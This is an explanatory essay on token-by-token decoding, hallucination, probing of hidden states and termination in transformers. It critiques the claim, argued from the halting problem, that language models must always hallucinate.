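# Whether language models can track the quality, length and consistency of an answer while writing it, and what this means for hallucination

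## How a language model produces an answer, and what tracking it would mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of text until it gives high probability to the continuations that people write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let users converse with a model of this kind. The answers are fluent and often right, but some include falsehoods in the same confident tone as the true statements around them. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations.

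Some writers argue that hallucinations cannot be prevented, because a model cannot determine, before it finishes an answer, whether the answer is good, where it will stop or whether it contradicts itself. *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) gives this argument in full. Evaluating it requires some understanding of how a language model produces text.

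### From probabilities to text

A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of tokens by multiplying together one probability per token:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. In a conversation, those tokens include the user's question and whatever the model has written so far.

To compute a factor, the model passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, at every position in the text. The hidden state at the last layer and latest position summarizes the context. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the last step. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, as long as the hidden state. The model multiplies this list by the hidden state entry by entry and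 adds up the results to get the token's score. It then exponentiates all the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. A vocabulary holds roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens, and every one gets a probability above zero, even if it makes no sense in context.

The model's output at each step is this whole distribution. A further procedure, called decoding, selects a token from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line segment divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a high one makes the probabilities more even.

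Neither searching for the most probable continuation nor plain sampling works well for long texts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the early model GPT-2 continue a story about unicorns. The search got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling produced gibberish, which they traced to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose combined probability makes them hard to avoid. According to Aboulalaâ, if the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly include at least one token from it, and the model then has to continue from there.

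Truncated sampling excludes the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from them. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is smaller when the model's distribution is concentrated and larger when it is flat.

The vocabulary also contains an end token, which is a candidate at every step. The answer stops when decoding selects this token or when the text reaches a maximum length, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes. The length is therefore usually determined during generation, according to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026). In probability theory, such a length is called a stopping time. Aboulalaâ adds that a model can in principle assign some probability to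 texts that never end, but cites a proof that the usual families of models do not.

### One answer, token by token

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model has written "The capital of France is". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 as the next token. Assume eight other tokens share the remaining 0.08 equally.

Greedy decoding always produces "Paris", while plain sampling produces it 92 times in 100. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.999, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.55. Top-k sampling with k = 5 keeps "Paris" and four wrong tokens, so an error remains possible. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only "Paris", because its probability of 0.92 already passes the threshold. The same model with the same hidden state can therefore answer correctly every time or incorrectly nearly half the time,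 depending on a setting outside the model.

Decoding appends "Paris" to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. The next token is a full stop. After that, the model assigns some probability to the end token and some to tokens such as "It", which would start a second sentence. If the end token has a probability of 0.8, plain sampling stops here four times in five on average and otherwise continues.

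Now suppose an unlucky draw had produced "Lyon". The decoding loop only adds tokens, so "Lyon" stays in the text and becomes part of the context for every later prediction. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that standard models cannot revise a token once they have sampled it, so an early mistake can spread through the rest of the text. A standard model can only add a correction after the error, as in "Lyon. No, that is wrong, it is Paris." Diffusion language models, which are less common, refine a whole passage over several steps and can replace an early token later.

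### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The same loop produces the trace as ordinary tokens and erases none of them. But the model has the whole trace in its context when it computes each token of the final answer, so it can write "Lyon" in the trace, reject it on review, and give only "Paris" as the final answer.

Visible second thoughts of this kind are common. *The Value Axis* (2026) examined 4,550 attempts at problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. About 35% of them (1,584) contained at least one phrase such as "Wait", "Hold on" or "I made a mistake". These phrases are a rough sign of reconsideration, but usually an accurate one. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used a similar list, and a manual check of 100 passages found real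 reconsideration or recalculation in 94%. A model that reconsiders can still get the answer wrong.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, as the word is used here, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term used to be narrower. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how it first meant text that departs from a source the model was supposed to follow, such as an article it was summarising, and then widened to cover untrue statements in general. Three different faults now share the name, and Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, have an example of each:

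- A false fact: an answer credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone.
- Unfaithfulness to a source: the supplied text places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary moves it to the mountain ranges.
- Self-contradiction: an answer reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3.

Classifications differ over where logical inconsistency belongs. Huang and colleagues treat it as a form of unfaithfulness, as does the eleven-category scheme *HAD* (2025), while Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, make it a separate type. The distinction is worth keeping because detecting each fault requires different information. A contradiction can be detected from the answer alone, while detecting unfaithfulness requires comparing the answer with the source, which is in the model's context. The model may lack the information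 to detect a false fact if its training never supplied the truth.

What a proof about hallucination shows also depends on how the term is defined. In the sense used here, an honest "I don't know" is not a hallucination, because it makes no false claim about the subject. In one of their proofs, Banerjee and colleagues count any output that differs from an ideal model's by even one character as a hallucination. By that standard, "It is Paris." is a hallucination if the ideal output is "Paris."

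### The claim, and when tracking could happen

Banerjee and colleagues argue from the undecidability of the halting problem that models "cannot know where exactly they will stop generating". They conclude that a model cannot know what it will generate or check it beforehand, and so can produce false or contradictory statements. Their claims about the stopping point, quality and consistency of an answer are separate, and some could be true even if others are false. For example, a model might estimate accurately whether its answer will be right but not how long it will be.

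"Beforehand" is also ambiguous, because tracking could happen at three times. The first is before the first token, when the model has processed only the question. Any information it has about the answer is a forecast, and random decoding limits how good that forecast can be. In Aboulalaâ's analogy, the random draw is a dart, which carries no information about language. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.92 and decoding is plain sampling, the best possible forecast that the next token will be "Paris" is 92%, for the model or for anyone else. Under greedy decoding there is no random draw and the question determines the answer, but a forecast must still come from what the model has computed before writing that answer.

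While writing an answer, a model can use what it has already written, and each new token narrows what can follow. Once it has a draft, it can read the text and look for faults instead of predicting what the text will contain. A reasoning trace lets the model do this checking before it begins the final answer.

In practice, forecasting an answer can be hard to distinguish from checking one already written. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a small model on logic puzzles that asked for a marked final-answer line. In 871 of 1,557 answers, the model had already stated the correct conclusion somewhere above that line. A measurement taken just before the line can therefore look like a forecast when it is a check on an answer already given.

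### Readable, used, reported

Saying that a model "knows" its answer is wrong can mean at least three things. Researchers may be able to extract this information from the model's hidden states (it is readable), the model's behaviour may depend on it (it is used), or the model may be able to state it in words (it is reported).

Kirin gives an example of information that can be read from a model's hidden states. A small classifier used the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. It predicted this better than the model's token probabilities did. Kirin compares such a classifier to a stethoscope, which picks up sounds the patient may not hear. The result does not show that the model uses the information.

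To show that a model uses information in its hidden states, researchers have to intervene on those states. *The Value Axis* identified a direction in the hidden states associated with being on the right track, pushed the states along it with varying strength, and measured how behaviour on benchmarks changed. If the behaviour shifts with the push, the model's later computation depends on that direction. It is harder to show whether the computation depends on it for the same reason when the states are left alone. The simplest case of reporting is a model that answers "Paris" and, when the user asks how sure it is, writes "95%".

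A model's hidden states may differ between right and wrong answers even when it writes "95%" after both. A model can also produce a sensible-looking confidence figure by imitating how people talk about easy and hard questions, even if its hidden states don't track whether its answer is right.

### Probes, AUROC and surface baselines

The classifier in Kirin's experiment is a probe. To build one, researchers collect many answers, label each as right or wrong, record the hidden states at a chosen layer and position, and fit a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score. They then test it on questions not used in the fitting. The data has to be split by question, so that the fitting and test sets don't share any. In an earlier paper, Kirin let items built from the same source appear in both sets, which made the results too high.

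The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In Kirin's test, the probe reached 0.758 and the token probabilities reached 0.515.

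AUROC measures only how well scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. A probe that gives every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49 has a perfect AUROC, though its scores are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is right. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Even then, its confidence may not help readers tell which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is well calibrated on average, but it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers.

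A probe may also reach a high AUROC just by picking up the length of an answer. Wrong answers tend to be longer, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do. Probes therefore need to be compared with a surface baseline, a prediction made without hidden states from features such as length, token probabilities and question type. Some probes do much better than length alone. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), length reached an AUROC of 0.664 and the probe reached 0.894. The probe's score fell only to 0.881 when the comparison was limited to answers of similar length.

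Probing a model's hidden states sometimes adds little to error detection based on other signals, such as the text of the answer. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked two models to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues and counted invented identifiers as errors. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the hidden states alone scored 0.944. A baseline that combined the text of the answer, the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers and the prompt scored 0.989, and adding the hidden states raised that score by 0.0016. The identifier alone gave a score of 0.983. On multiple-choice questions, the probes were weaker but added more to the baseline. For the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, they raised the score from 0.747 to 0.806, but the gain shrank from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full written response.

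Token probabilities are computed from the hidden states, so a probe may improve only slightly on a strong token-probability baseline because the output already contains the information the probe would find. A small gain therefore does not mean that the model lacks the information. The more serious worry is that a probe recognises hard questions and detects nothing about the particular answer. Kirin tests for this by comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds difficulty constant.

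## The argument from the halting problem

Banerjee and colleagues divide the work of a language model into stages, from collecting training data to checking facts, and argue that every stage has some chance of producing a hallucination. The argument outlined earlier concerns the writing stage, where they hold that no training can prevent hallucination. It has four steps:

1. The halting problem is undecidable for language models, so a model cannot know how long its answer will be.
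2. A model that does not know the length of its answer cannot know what the answer will be.
3. A model that does not know its answer cannot check it in advance, so it can generate anything.
4. "Anything" includes false and contradictory statements.

The argument from the halting problem includes formal proofs that halting is undecidable for language models and that no algorithm can predict a model's output. Its other steps are informal.

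### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 10, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. His proof used an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, which has a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. A Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

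The usual proof assumes that a procedure H solves the halting problem and derives a contradiction. Given H, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would finish when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H's answer is "finishes" and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers about it. That answer is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist.

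A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no procedure solves all its cases, but many practical cases can still be easy. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition and asked whether each would always finish. They scored the verdicts with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5 reached 0.98 on the programs that finish and 0.97 on those that can run forever. When they took ten verdicts per program and counted any disagreement as "unknown", GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third in the competition, against specialised tools.

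The models could often predict what a program would do without being able to prove it. For programs that can run forever, they also had to describe an endless path through the code, and an automatic checker accepted only 41% of the descriptions that accompanied GPT-5's correct verdicts. Performance fell as the programs got longer.

### The reduction from Turing machines

Banerjee and colleagues first argue that halting is undecidable for language models because language models are Turing machines and halting is undecidable for Turing machines. The conclusion does not follow, because a problem can be undecidable for a large collection of programs and easy for some of them. For example, programs with no loops or repeated calls always finish. Banerjee and colleagues anticipate this objection and add a reduction, which is a proof that solving one problem would also solve another that has no solution.

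The reduction assumes that a procedure H can determine, for every language model and prompt, whether the model will stop. For any Turing machine and input, a language model can be set up to simulate the machine step by step and stop exactly when the machine does. Applying H to this model would reveal whether the machine halts, so H would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The reduction works only if language models can simulate every Turing machine. Banerjee and colleagues support this claim by citing *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023). Schuurmans connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. A small control program fetched a prompt from the memory, passed it to the model, stored the values from the model's response, and fetched the next prompt. The combined system could simulate a universal Turing machine,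 which can simulate any other Turing machine.

This result depends on the external memory. Schuurmans points out that without it, a deterministic model that reads a bounded amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. The control loop in his system stops when the memory contains the instruction "halt", so it can run forever if that never happens. Each response from the model is a short string of assignments. The undecidable quantity is therefore the number of times the loop calls the model, not the length of a single answer.

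Halting is decidable for a finite automaton. For example, a model with two ordinary tokens and an end token that uses greedy decoding and reads only the last three tokens has eight possible windows. Once the window is full, the model must either select the end token or repeat a window within eight steps. Greedy decoding always continues the same window in the same way, so after a repeat the text will cycle forever. Halting is still decidable for a real model, but deciding it is hopeless in practice for some prompts, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096 give 10²⁰⁴⁸⁰ possible windows, far too many for anyone to wait for a repeat.

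A later result supports the reduction better. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the external memory and used the text itself as storage. The model reads a window at the start of a long string, the decoding procedure adds the model's output to the end, and the window moves along one position, so the model eventually reads what it wrote earlier. With one fixed system prompt and greedy decoding, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a system that can simulate a universal Turing machine.

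Halting is therefore undecidable for a language model that uses this form of decoding on text of unlimited length. These conditions differ from ordinary use. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure "might seem peculiar", since developers train a model to predict the token right after its window rather than one at the end of a longer string. When the input fits inside the window, the procedure is the same as ordinary decoding.

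### What a token limit changes

Deployed models also have a maximum output length. If the limit is N tokens, every answer ends within N tokens, so the answer to the halting question is always "yes".

The exact length is computable too, by running a copy of the model on the same prompt with the same settings and random numbers and counting the tokens. If N is 4,000, this takes at most 4,000 steps. An unlimited Turing machine allows no such test, because an observer who has watched it for 4,000 steps may not know when, or whether, it will stop.

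Running the copy also shows whether the answer reaches an end token before the limit. This matters because a defender of the argument could reply that the limit is an external cut-off and that the real question is where the model would stop by itself. Only answers that hit the limit leave that question open, and the limit determines their actual length. Running a copy takes as long as writing the answer, so it is also fair to object that it gives no advance knowledge. But that objection is about how long a prediction takes, while undecidability means that no procedure works, however much time or computation it is given.

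Banerjee and colleagues infer that a model "can never predict" how many tokens it will generate, but this would not follow even if models had no token limit. The theorem shows that no single procedure can succeed for every model and every prompt, which leaves success possible in particular cases. A program that always prints "This sentence has five words." halts and gives its own length correctly. Likewise, a model that could simulate any Turing machine might still forecast accurately that its answer to "Reply with yes or no" will be one word long.

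### The proof against a predictor

The second proof is about the content of the output. Banerjee and colleagues suppose that an algorithm PA can predict exactly what a language model L will output for an input I. PA returns the output and accepts if the output is finite, and rejects if it is infinite.

They then define an algorithm X, which takes a language model L and runs PA on L with L itself as the input. X loops forever if PA accepts and halts if PA rejects. Running X on itself produces a contradiction, because PA accepts when it predicts a finite output and rejects when it predicts an infinite one, so X always does the opposite of what PA predicts. This is Turing's construction, with PA in place of H.

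The proof assumes that PA makes correct predictions about language models, so a failure on X refutes this assumption only if X is a language model. X is a program that copies its input, calls the predictor and acts on the result, and the proof does not show that a language model can do this. The result of Schuurmans and colleagues could fill the gap, because a model with unlimited text could simulate X, but the proof would then need the same conditions as the reduction. This repair fails if there is a token limit, because a model that must stop after N tokens cannot loop forever when PA accepts.

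The proof also sets a very high standard, since PA must predict every output of every model word for word, and a single case built to contradict it is enough to make it fail. The theorem still allows a predictor that is wrong about X but right about every question people ask. It also allows one that cannot reproduce an answer exactly but can estimate whether the answer will be correct.

### From an unknown length to a false statement

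The step from length to content is partly sound. Predicting the exact output includes predicting its length, so a model that cannot predict the length cannot predict the exact output. But it can still predict a good deal about the output. In the Paris example, it is uncertain whether a second sentence will follow, but this has little effect on whether the answer will name the right city.

Rice's theorem, which Sultan and colleagues cite, connects undecidability to quality more directly, without an argument about length. It generalises Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program does. Printing a true statement is such a property, so no procedure can determine for every program whether its output will be true. Like the halting theorem, however, it concerns arbitrary programs with unlimited memory and doesn't rule out determining the answer for a particular program.

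Undecidability does not imply that a model "can generate anything". For example, a program could simulate a Turing machine, print the letter "a" after each simulated step, and stop when the machine stops. No general procedure can determine the length of its output, but the program can never print a "b".

For a language model under plain sampling, the claim is true for a much simpler reason that requires no halting argument. Every token has a probability above zero, and the probability of any finite text that ends with the end token is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. In the Paris example, "Lyon" would come up about once in a hundred draws.

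Changing the decoding method removes this possibility. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 reduces the probability of "Lyon" at that position to zero, and greedy decoding leaves only one possible answer. Neither change guarantees a true answer, because a model that gives "Lyon" the highest probability can still produce it. That error comes from what the model has learned, not from the range of texts it could in principle generate.

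Banerjee and colleagues also argue that a model could predict its output only by considering all possible outputs, including infinite ones, and picking the most probable. Decoding does not choose whole answers this way, but even this task can be finite. Suppose the full stop after "Paris" is almost certain. With the earlier probabilities of 0.92 for "Paris" and 0.8 for the end token, the answer that ends there has a probability of about 0.74. All other answers share the remaining 0.26, so we know that none of them is more probable without examining any of the infinitely many alternatives.

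#### Random draws and undecidable questions

According to Banerjee and colleagues, the output is uncertain because decoding draws tokens at random and because halting is undecidable. These are different kinds of uncertainty. Randomness limits how well anyone can predict a draw, even if they know the exact probabilities. Undecidability need not involve chance. A Turing machine follows fixed rules and either halts on a given input or does not, but there is no general method for finding out which.

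Uncertainty about the length of a short sampled answer comes mostly from the randomness of sampling. Suppose a model selects the end token with a probability of 0.8 after each sentence. Nobody can tell in advance how many sentences a particular answer will have, but the average is 1.25, and only 0.8% of answers will go beyond three sentences, so a forecast can be informative without being exact. Whether endless output has a positive probability depends on how the probability of the end token changes as the text grows. Undecidability does not make it positive, contrary to what Banerjee and colleagues suggest.

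#### Possible and probable errors

Banerjee and colleagues accept that better models may hallucinate less often, but claim that the probability of hallucination can never reach zero. Their argument gives no way to tell whether that probability is one in ten or one in a trillion.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to impossibility proofs in general and cites this one as an example. Such proofs may show that a model fails on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs can still have a very small total probability. Suppose half of all inputs are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on. Infinitely many possible inputs are longer than 30 characters, but together they make up about one input in a billion. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations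 are a practical problem, the cause is the training data or the algorithms.

The argument's final step also has a gap. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises Banerjee and colleagues as holding that models must hallucinate because they cannot detect and eliminate hallucinations by themselves. But an output can be correct even if the model cannot check it in advance. A pocket calculator does not predict its result before computing it, and its results are reliable because its method is. The lack of a check matters when the method makes mistakes, and how often it does so is an empirical question. A model with a reasoning trace can also check a draft before giving its final answer, a possibility the argument leaves out.

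### The countdown prompt

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate their claims with a prompt they gave to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The chatbots had to write a random five-word sentence, preceded by statements of how many words remain. Five words before the end, the answer should contain "Exactly five more words left". A similar statement should appear ten words before the end, and so on until no more can be added.

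Each of these statements is itself five words long, so a correct answer always has room for another one at the front:

- Rain fell on the roof.
- Exactly five more words left. Rain fell on the roof.
- Exactly ten more words left. Exactly five more words left. Rain fell on the roof.

The process never ends. Banerjee and colleagues note that a human would build the text from right to left, but a model writes from left to right and would have to start "at infinity", so they conclude that it must hallucinate. None of the three chatbots gave the expected response, and the researchers say that this one prompt verified every reason they had given.

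No finite text satisfies the instruction, so even a person who works from right to left never finishes. Failing at this task therefore isn't evidence about whether a writer can foresee the length of an ordinary answer. The task also doesn't force anyone to state a falsehood, because a correct reply would explain that the countdown has no beginning. In addition, the printed prompt mistakenly has "Exactly five more words left" ten words before the end, where it would be false. The expected response has "ten" there.

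Banerjee and colleagues report that some sentences in the responses were not five words long and that the models did not keep adding statements as instructed. These are ordinary errors of counting and instruction-following, and the evidence comes from one prompt and three chatbots. A finite version of the prompt would be a fairer test. A model asked to count down from fifteen could write the three statements in order and finish with a five-word sentence. It would need to choose a length and keep to it, which does not require solving the halting problem.

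### Later versions and replies

Several later papers repeat or adapt the argument. The survey by Li and colleagues follows it closely. They write that a model cannot predict how many tokens it will generate, and they use this claim, alongside a separate argument from Gödel's theorem, to explain both unfaithful answers and logical inconsistencies. They also describe models as "oblivious to output quality, termination points, and logical consistency" until the output is final.

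Li and colleagues support that description with an example about greedy decoding. The successive tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 1, 1 and 1 in one possible answer, and 0.6, 0.7 and 1 in another. Greedy decoding picks the second answer because its first token is more probable, but Li and colleagues rate the first as better because it has less total uncertainty on their measure. However, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.40 for the first answer and 0.42 for the second, so greedy decoding found the more probable one. More importantly, the example describes a decoding rule and does not measure what a model's hidden states contain about quality, length or consistency. Li and colleagues add that prompting a model to reason step by step gives it a rudimentary grasp of all three, which suggests a practical weakness rather than a logical barrier.

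Other papers treat halting as a question that a user puts to the model, such as "Will this loop terminate?" In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) cite Banerjee and colleagues to support the claim that hallucination is inevitable, but their own theorem is about these questions. They prove that any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could store the correct answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest, which would solve the halting problem. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) adapt the proof to models that assign probabilities to the two answers.

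These proofs avoid the difficulties with simulation because they do not require the model to be a universal computer. But they concern a model's ability to answer questions about other programs. A model could be wrong about infinitely many programs and still correctly predict the length of every answer it gives.

The proofs also depend on the model having to answer. Mohsin and colleagues allow only yes or no in their theorem and describe a refusal as revealing incompleteness. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) responds to such arguments that a model can say "I don't know", which differs from the correct answer but should not simply count as wrong. Suzuki and colleagues make the same point about questions that mathematics cannot settle, where saying so is an acceptable answer. Abstaining is a realistic option for halting questions. In the competition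 that Sultan and colleagues used, "unknown" scores 0, while wrongly declaring that a program always finishes loses 32 points.

Xu also objects that real inputs and outputs have finite lengths, so the number of possible cases is finite. He directs this at a different inevitability theorem, but it is consistent with the point about token limits. Xu still considers hallucination inevitable, because no finite experience can guarantee correct generalisation to new situations.

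### The cost of looking ahead

These objections do not refute the weaker claim that predicting the result of a long computation may take as much work as performing it. An adaptation of Turing's construction shows this for programs with a time limit. Suppose a predictor always determines correctly whether a program will stop within N steps, and never needs more than a tenth of N steps. Then one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. If the prediction is "stops in time", the program idles until step N has passed. If the prediction is "does not stop in time", the program stops at once, which is within the limit because the prediction used at most a tenth of the steps. The predictor is wrong in both cases, so no predictor can be both always right and always much faster than running the program.

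This version does not require unlimited memory or endless output, so it still applies when a model has a token limit. It also fits how language models work. Before writing the first token of an answer, a model makes one pass through its layers to process the prompt. A 4,000-token answer takes thousands more passes, each of which can build on the tokens already written. If a problem needs all that computation, the hidden states at the start are unlikely to contain the result.

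In one number game, for example, a player starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1, repeating until the result is 1. If a user asks a model to write out the whole sequence, there are 11 numbers starting from 26 and 112 starting from 27. The obvious way to find the length is to work through the sequence, although a model might remember the figure for 27 from its training data. A request to count from 1 to 112 also produces 112 numbers, but the length of that answer is clear from the request.

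The limit applies to exact predictions in the worst case, so it does not rule out good estimates on most questions or exact predictions on easy ones. It also does not prevent a model from checking its answer afterwards. Once a model has written out the sequence from 27, it can check each number against the one before it with one short calculation.

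## How an answer ends, and whether its length is set in advance

In the halting argument, a program either stops or it doesn't. A model that samples its tokens has some chance of stopping at every step, and these chances determine how long its answers are likely to be.

### The chance of stopping at each step

Let h(t) be the probability that the end token comes at step t if the answer has not ended earlier. An answer passes n tokens only if it fails to end at each of the first n steps, so:

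P(length > n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

If h(t), the chance that an answer ends at token t given that it hasn't already ended, is 0.01 throughout, the chance that the answer runs past 300 tokens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the average length is 100 tokens. The chance of running past n tokens shrinks towards zero as n grows, so an endless answer has probability zero.

The result changes if the stopping probability falls too quickly. Suppose h(t) = 1/(t + 1)², which is 1/4 at the first step and 1/9 at the second. The product then simplifies to (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which is 3/4 after one step, 2/3 after two and 50.2% after 300, and never drops below one half. An answer therefore has a 50% chance of never ending, even though the model could stop at any step.

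If h(t) falls more slowly, as in h(t) = 1/(t + 1), the product is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. Every answer then ends, although a few are so long that the average length is infinite.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model "tight" if the probability that its text never ends is zero. This is true exactly when h(t) reaches 1 at some step or the sum h(1) + h(2) + h(3) + … grows without limit. A model is therefore tight if h(t) is always 0.01, or if it falls through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It is not tight if h(t) falls through 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, because that sum never exceeds 0.65.

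In real text, the chance of stopping depends on the words so far. It is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and may be high after a complete answer, like the 0.8 after "The capital of France is Paris." For a given prompt, h(t) is the average of this chance over all the unfinished texts the model could have written by step t, weighted by their probabilities.

### Why transformers stop under plain sampling

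Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine information from different positions in the text through a step called attention. Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The proof has four steps:

1. The vocabulary is finite and the signals that mark each token's position are bounded, so the lists of numbers that enter the first layer all lie within a bounded region.
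2. Attention replaces each list with a weighted average of lists from the text so far. An average cannot be larger than the largest thing in it, whether the text has ten tokens or ten million.
3. The other operations in a layer are continuous, so they turn one bounded region into another. After a fixed number of layers, the final hidden state still lies in a bounded region that does not depend on the length of the text.
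4. The end token's probability varies continuously with the hidden state and is always above zero. Over such a region it has a smallest value, ε, which is also above zero.

The chance that the text runs past n tokens is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Step 2 does not hold for every network. In a recurrent network, an older design, the hidden state can keep growing as the text gets longer. Du and colleagues give an example in which the end token's probability falls so fast that the text has about a 30% chance of never ending.

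The result is sound under these assumptions. The same reasoning applies to the many recent models that mark position by rotating lists of numbers inside the attention step, because attention still computes an average. One gap is that the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round extremely small probabilities to zero. The theorem also gives no useful limit on length, since it allows an average of a billion tokens if ε is one in a billion.

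Still, the theorem implies that a transformer under plain sampling ends its answer with probability 1, whatever the prompt. This doesn't contradict the undecidability result for language models, because that result relied on simulating a Turing machine with greedy decoding.

### How decoding can exclude the end token

Truncated sampling and greedy decoding can remove this guarantee. Suppose that at every step the end token has a probability of 0.01 and ranks sixth. Plain sampling stops after 100 tokens on average, while top-k sampling with k = 5 never stops, because it chooses only from the five most probable tokens.

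*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that any decoding method that leaves out at least one token at every step can produce text that never ends. The proof uses a model that ends with probability 1 under plain sampling but always gives the end token the lowest probability, so these methods never select it. The proof does not show that any model in use behaves this way.

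Their experiments suggest that the problem did occur in early models. They trained small recurrent networks on Wikipedia text and counted the continuations that had not ended after 1,500 tokens. For one type of network, greedy decoding left about 12% unfinished and plain sampling left none. With a small version of GPT-2 and a lower limit of 500 tokens, greedy decoding left 38% unfinished.

For top-k and top-p sampling, Welleck and colleagues propose keeping the end token among the candidates at every step. Rescaling the candidates' probabilities can only raise the end token's probability, so the text is again guaranteed to end eventually. This doesn't help greedy decoding, so they also built a version of GPT-2 in which the end token's probability rises at every step until it exceeds that of every other token. All of its continuations ended, but it predicted ordinary text less well.

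### Repetition loops

Answers that fail to end usually repeat themselves. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculate how long a loop will last. The text in a loop is predictable, so the probability of another copy is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Suppose the repeated line has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.999. With plain sampling, the model completes the next copy 99% of the time and all of the next hundred copies 37% of the time. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 leaves only the repeated token at every position, so the loop cannot end. Chen and Wang call such a loop "locked".

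Researchers gave eleven open models passages that repeated the same text up to 200 times and computed whether each sampling method still allowed the model to stop repeating. With p = 0.9, 71% to 100% of the texts, depending on the model, gave it no chance to stop at any point in the last ten copies. This happened with none of the texts under plain sampling. Repetition becomes hard to escape because a model grows more confident in it with each copy already in the text.

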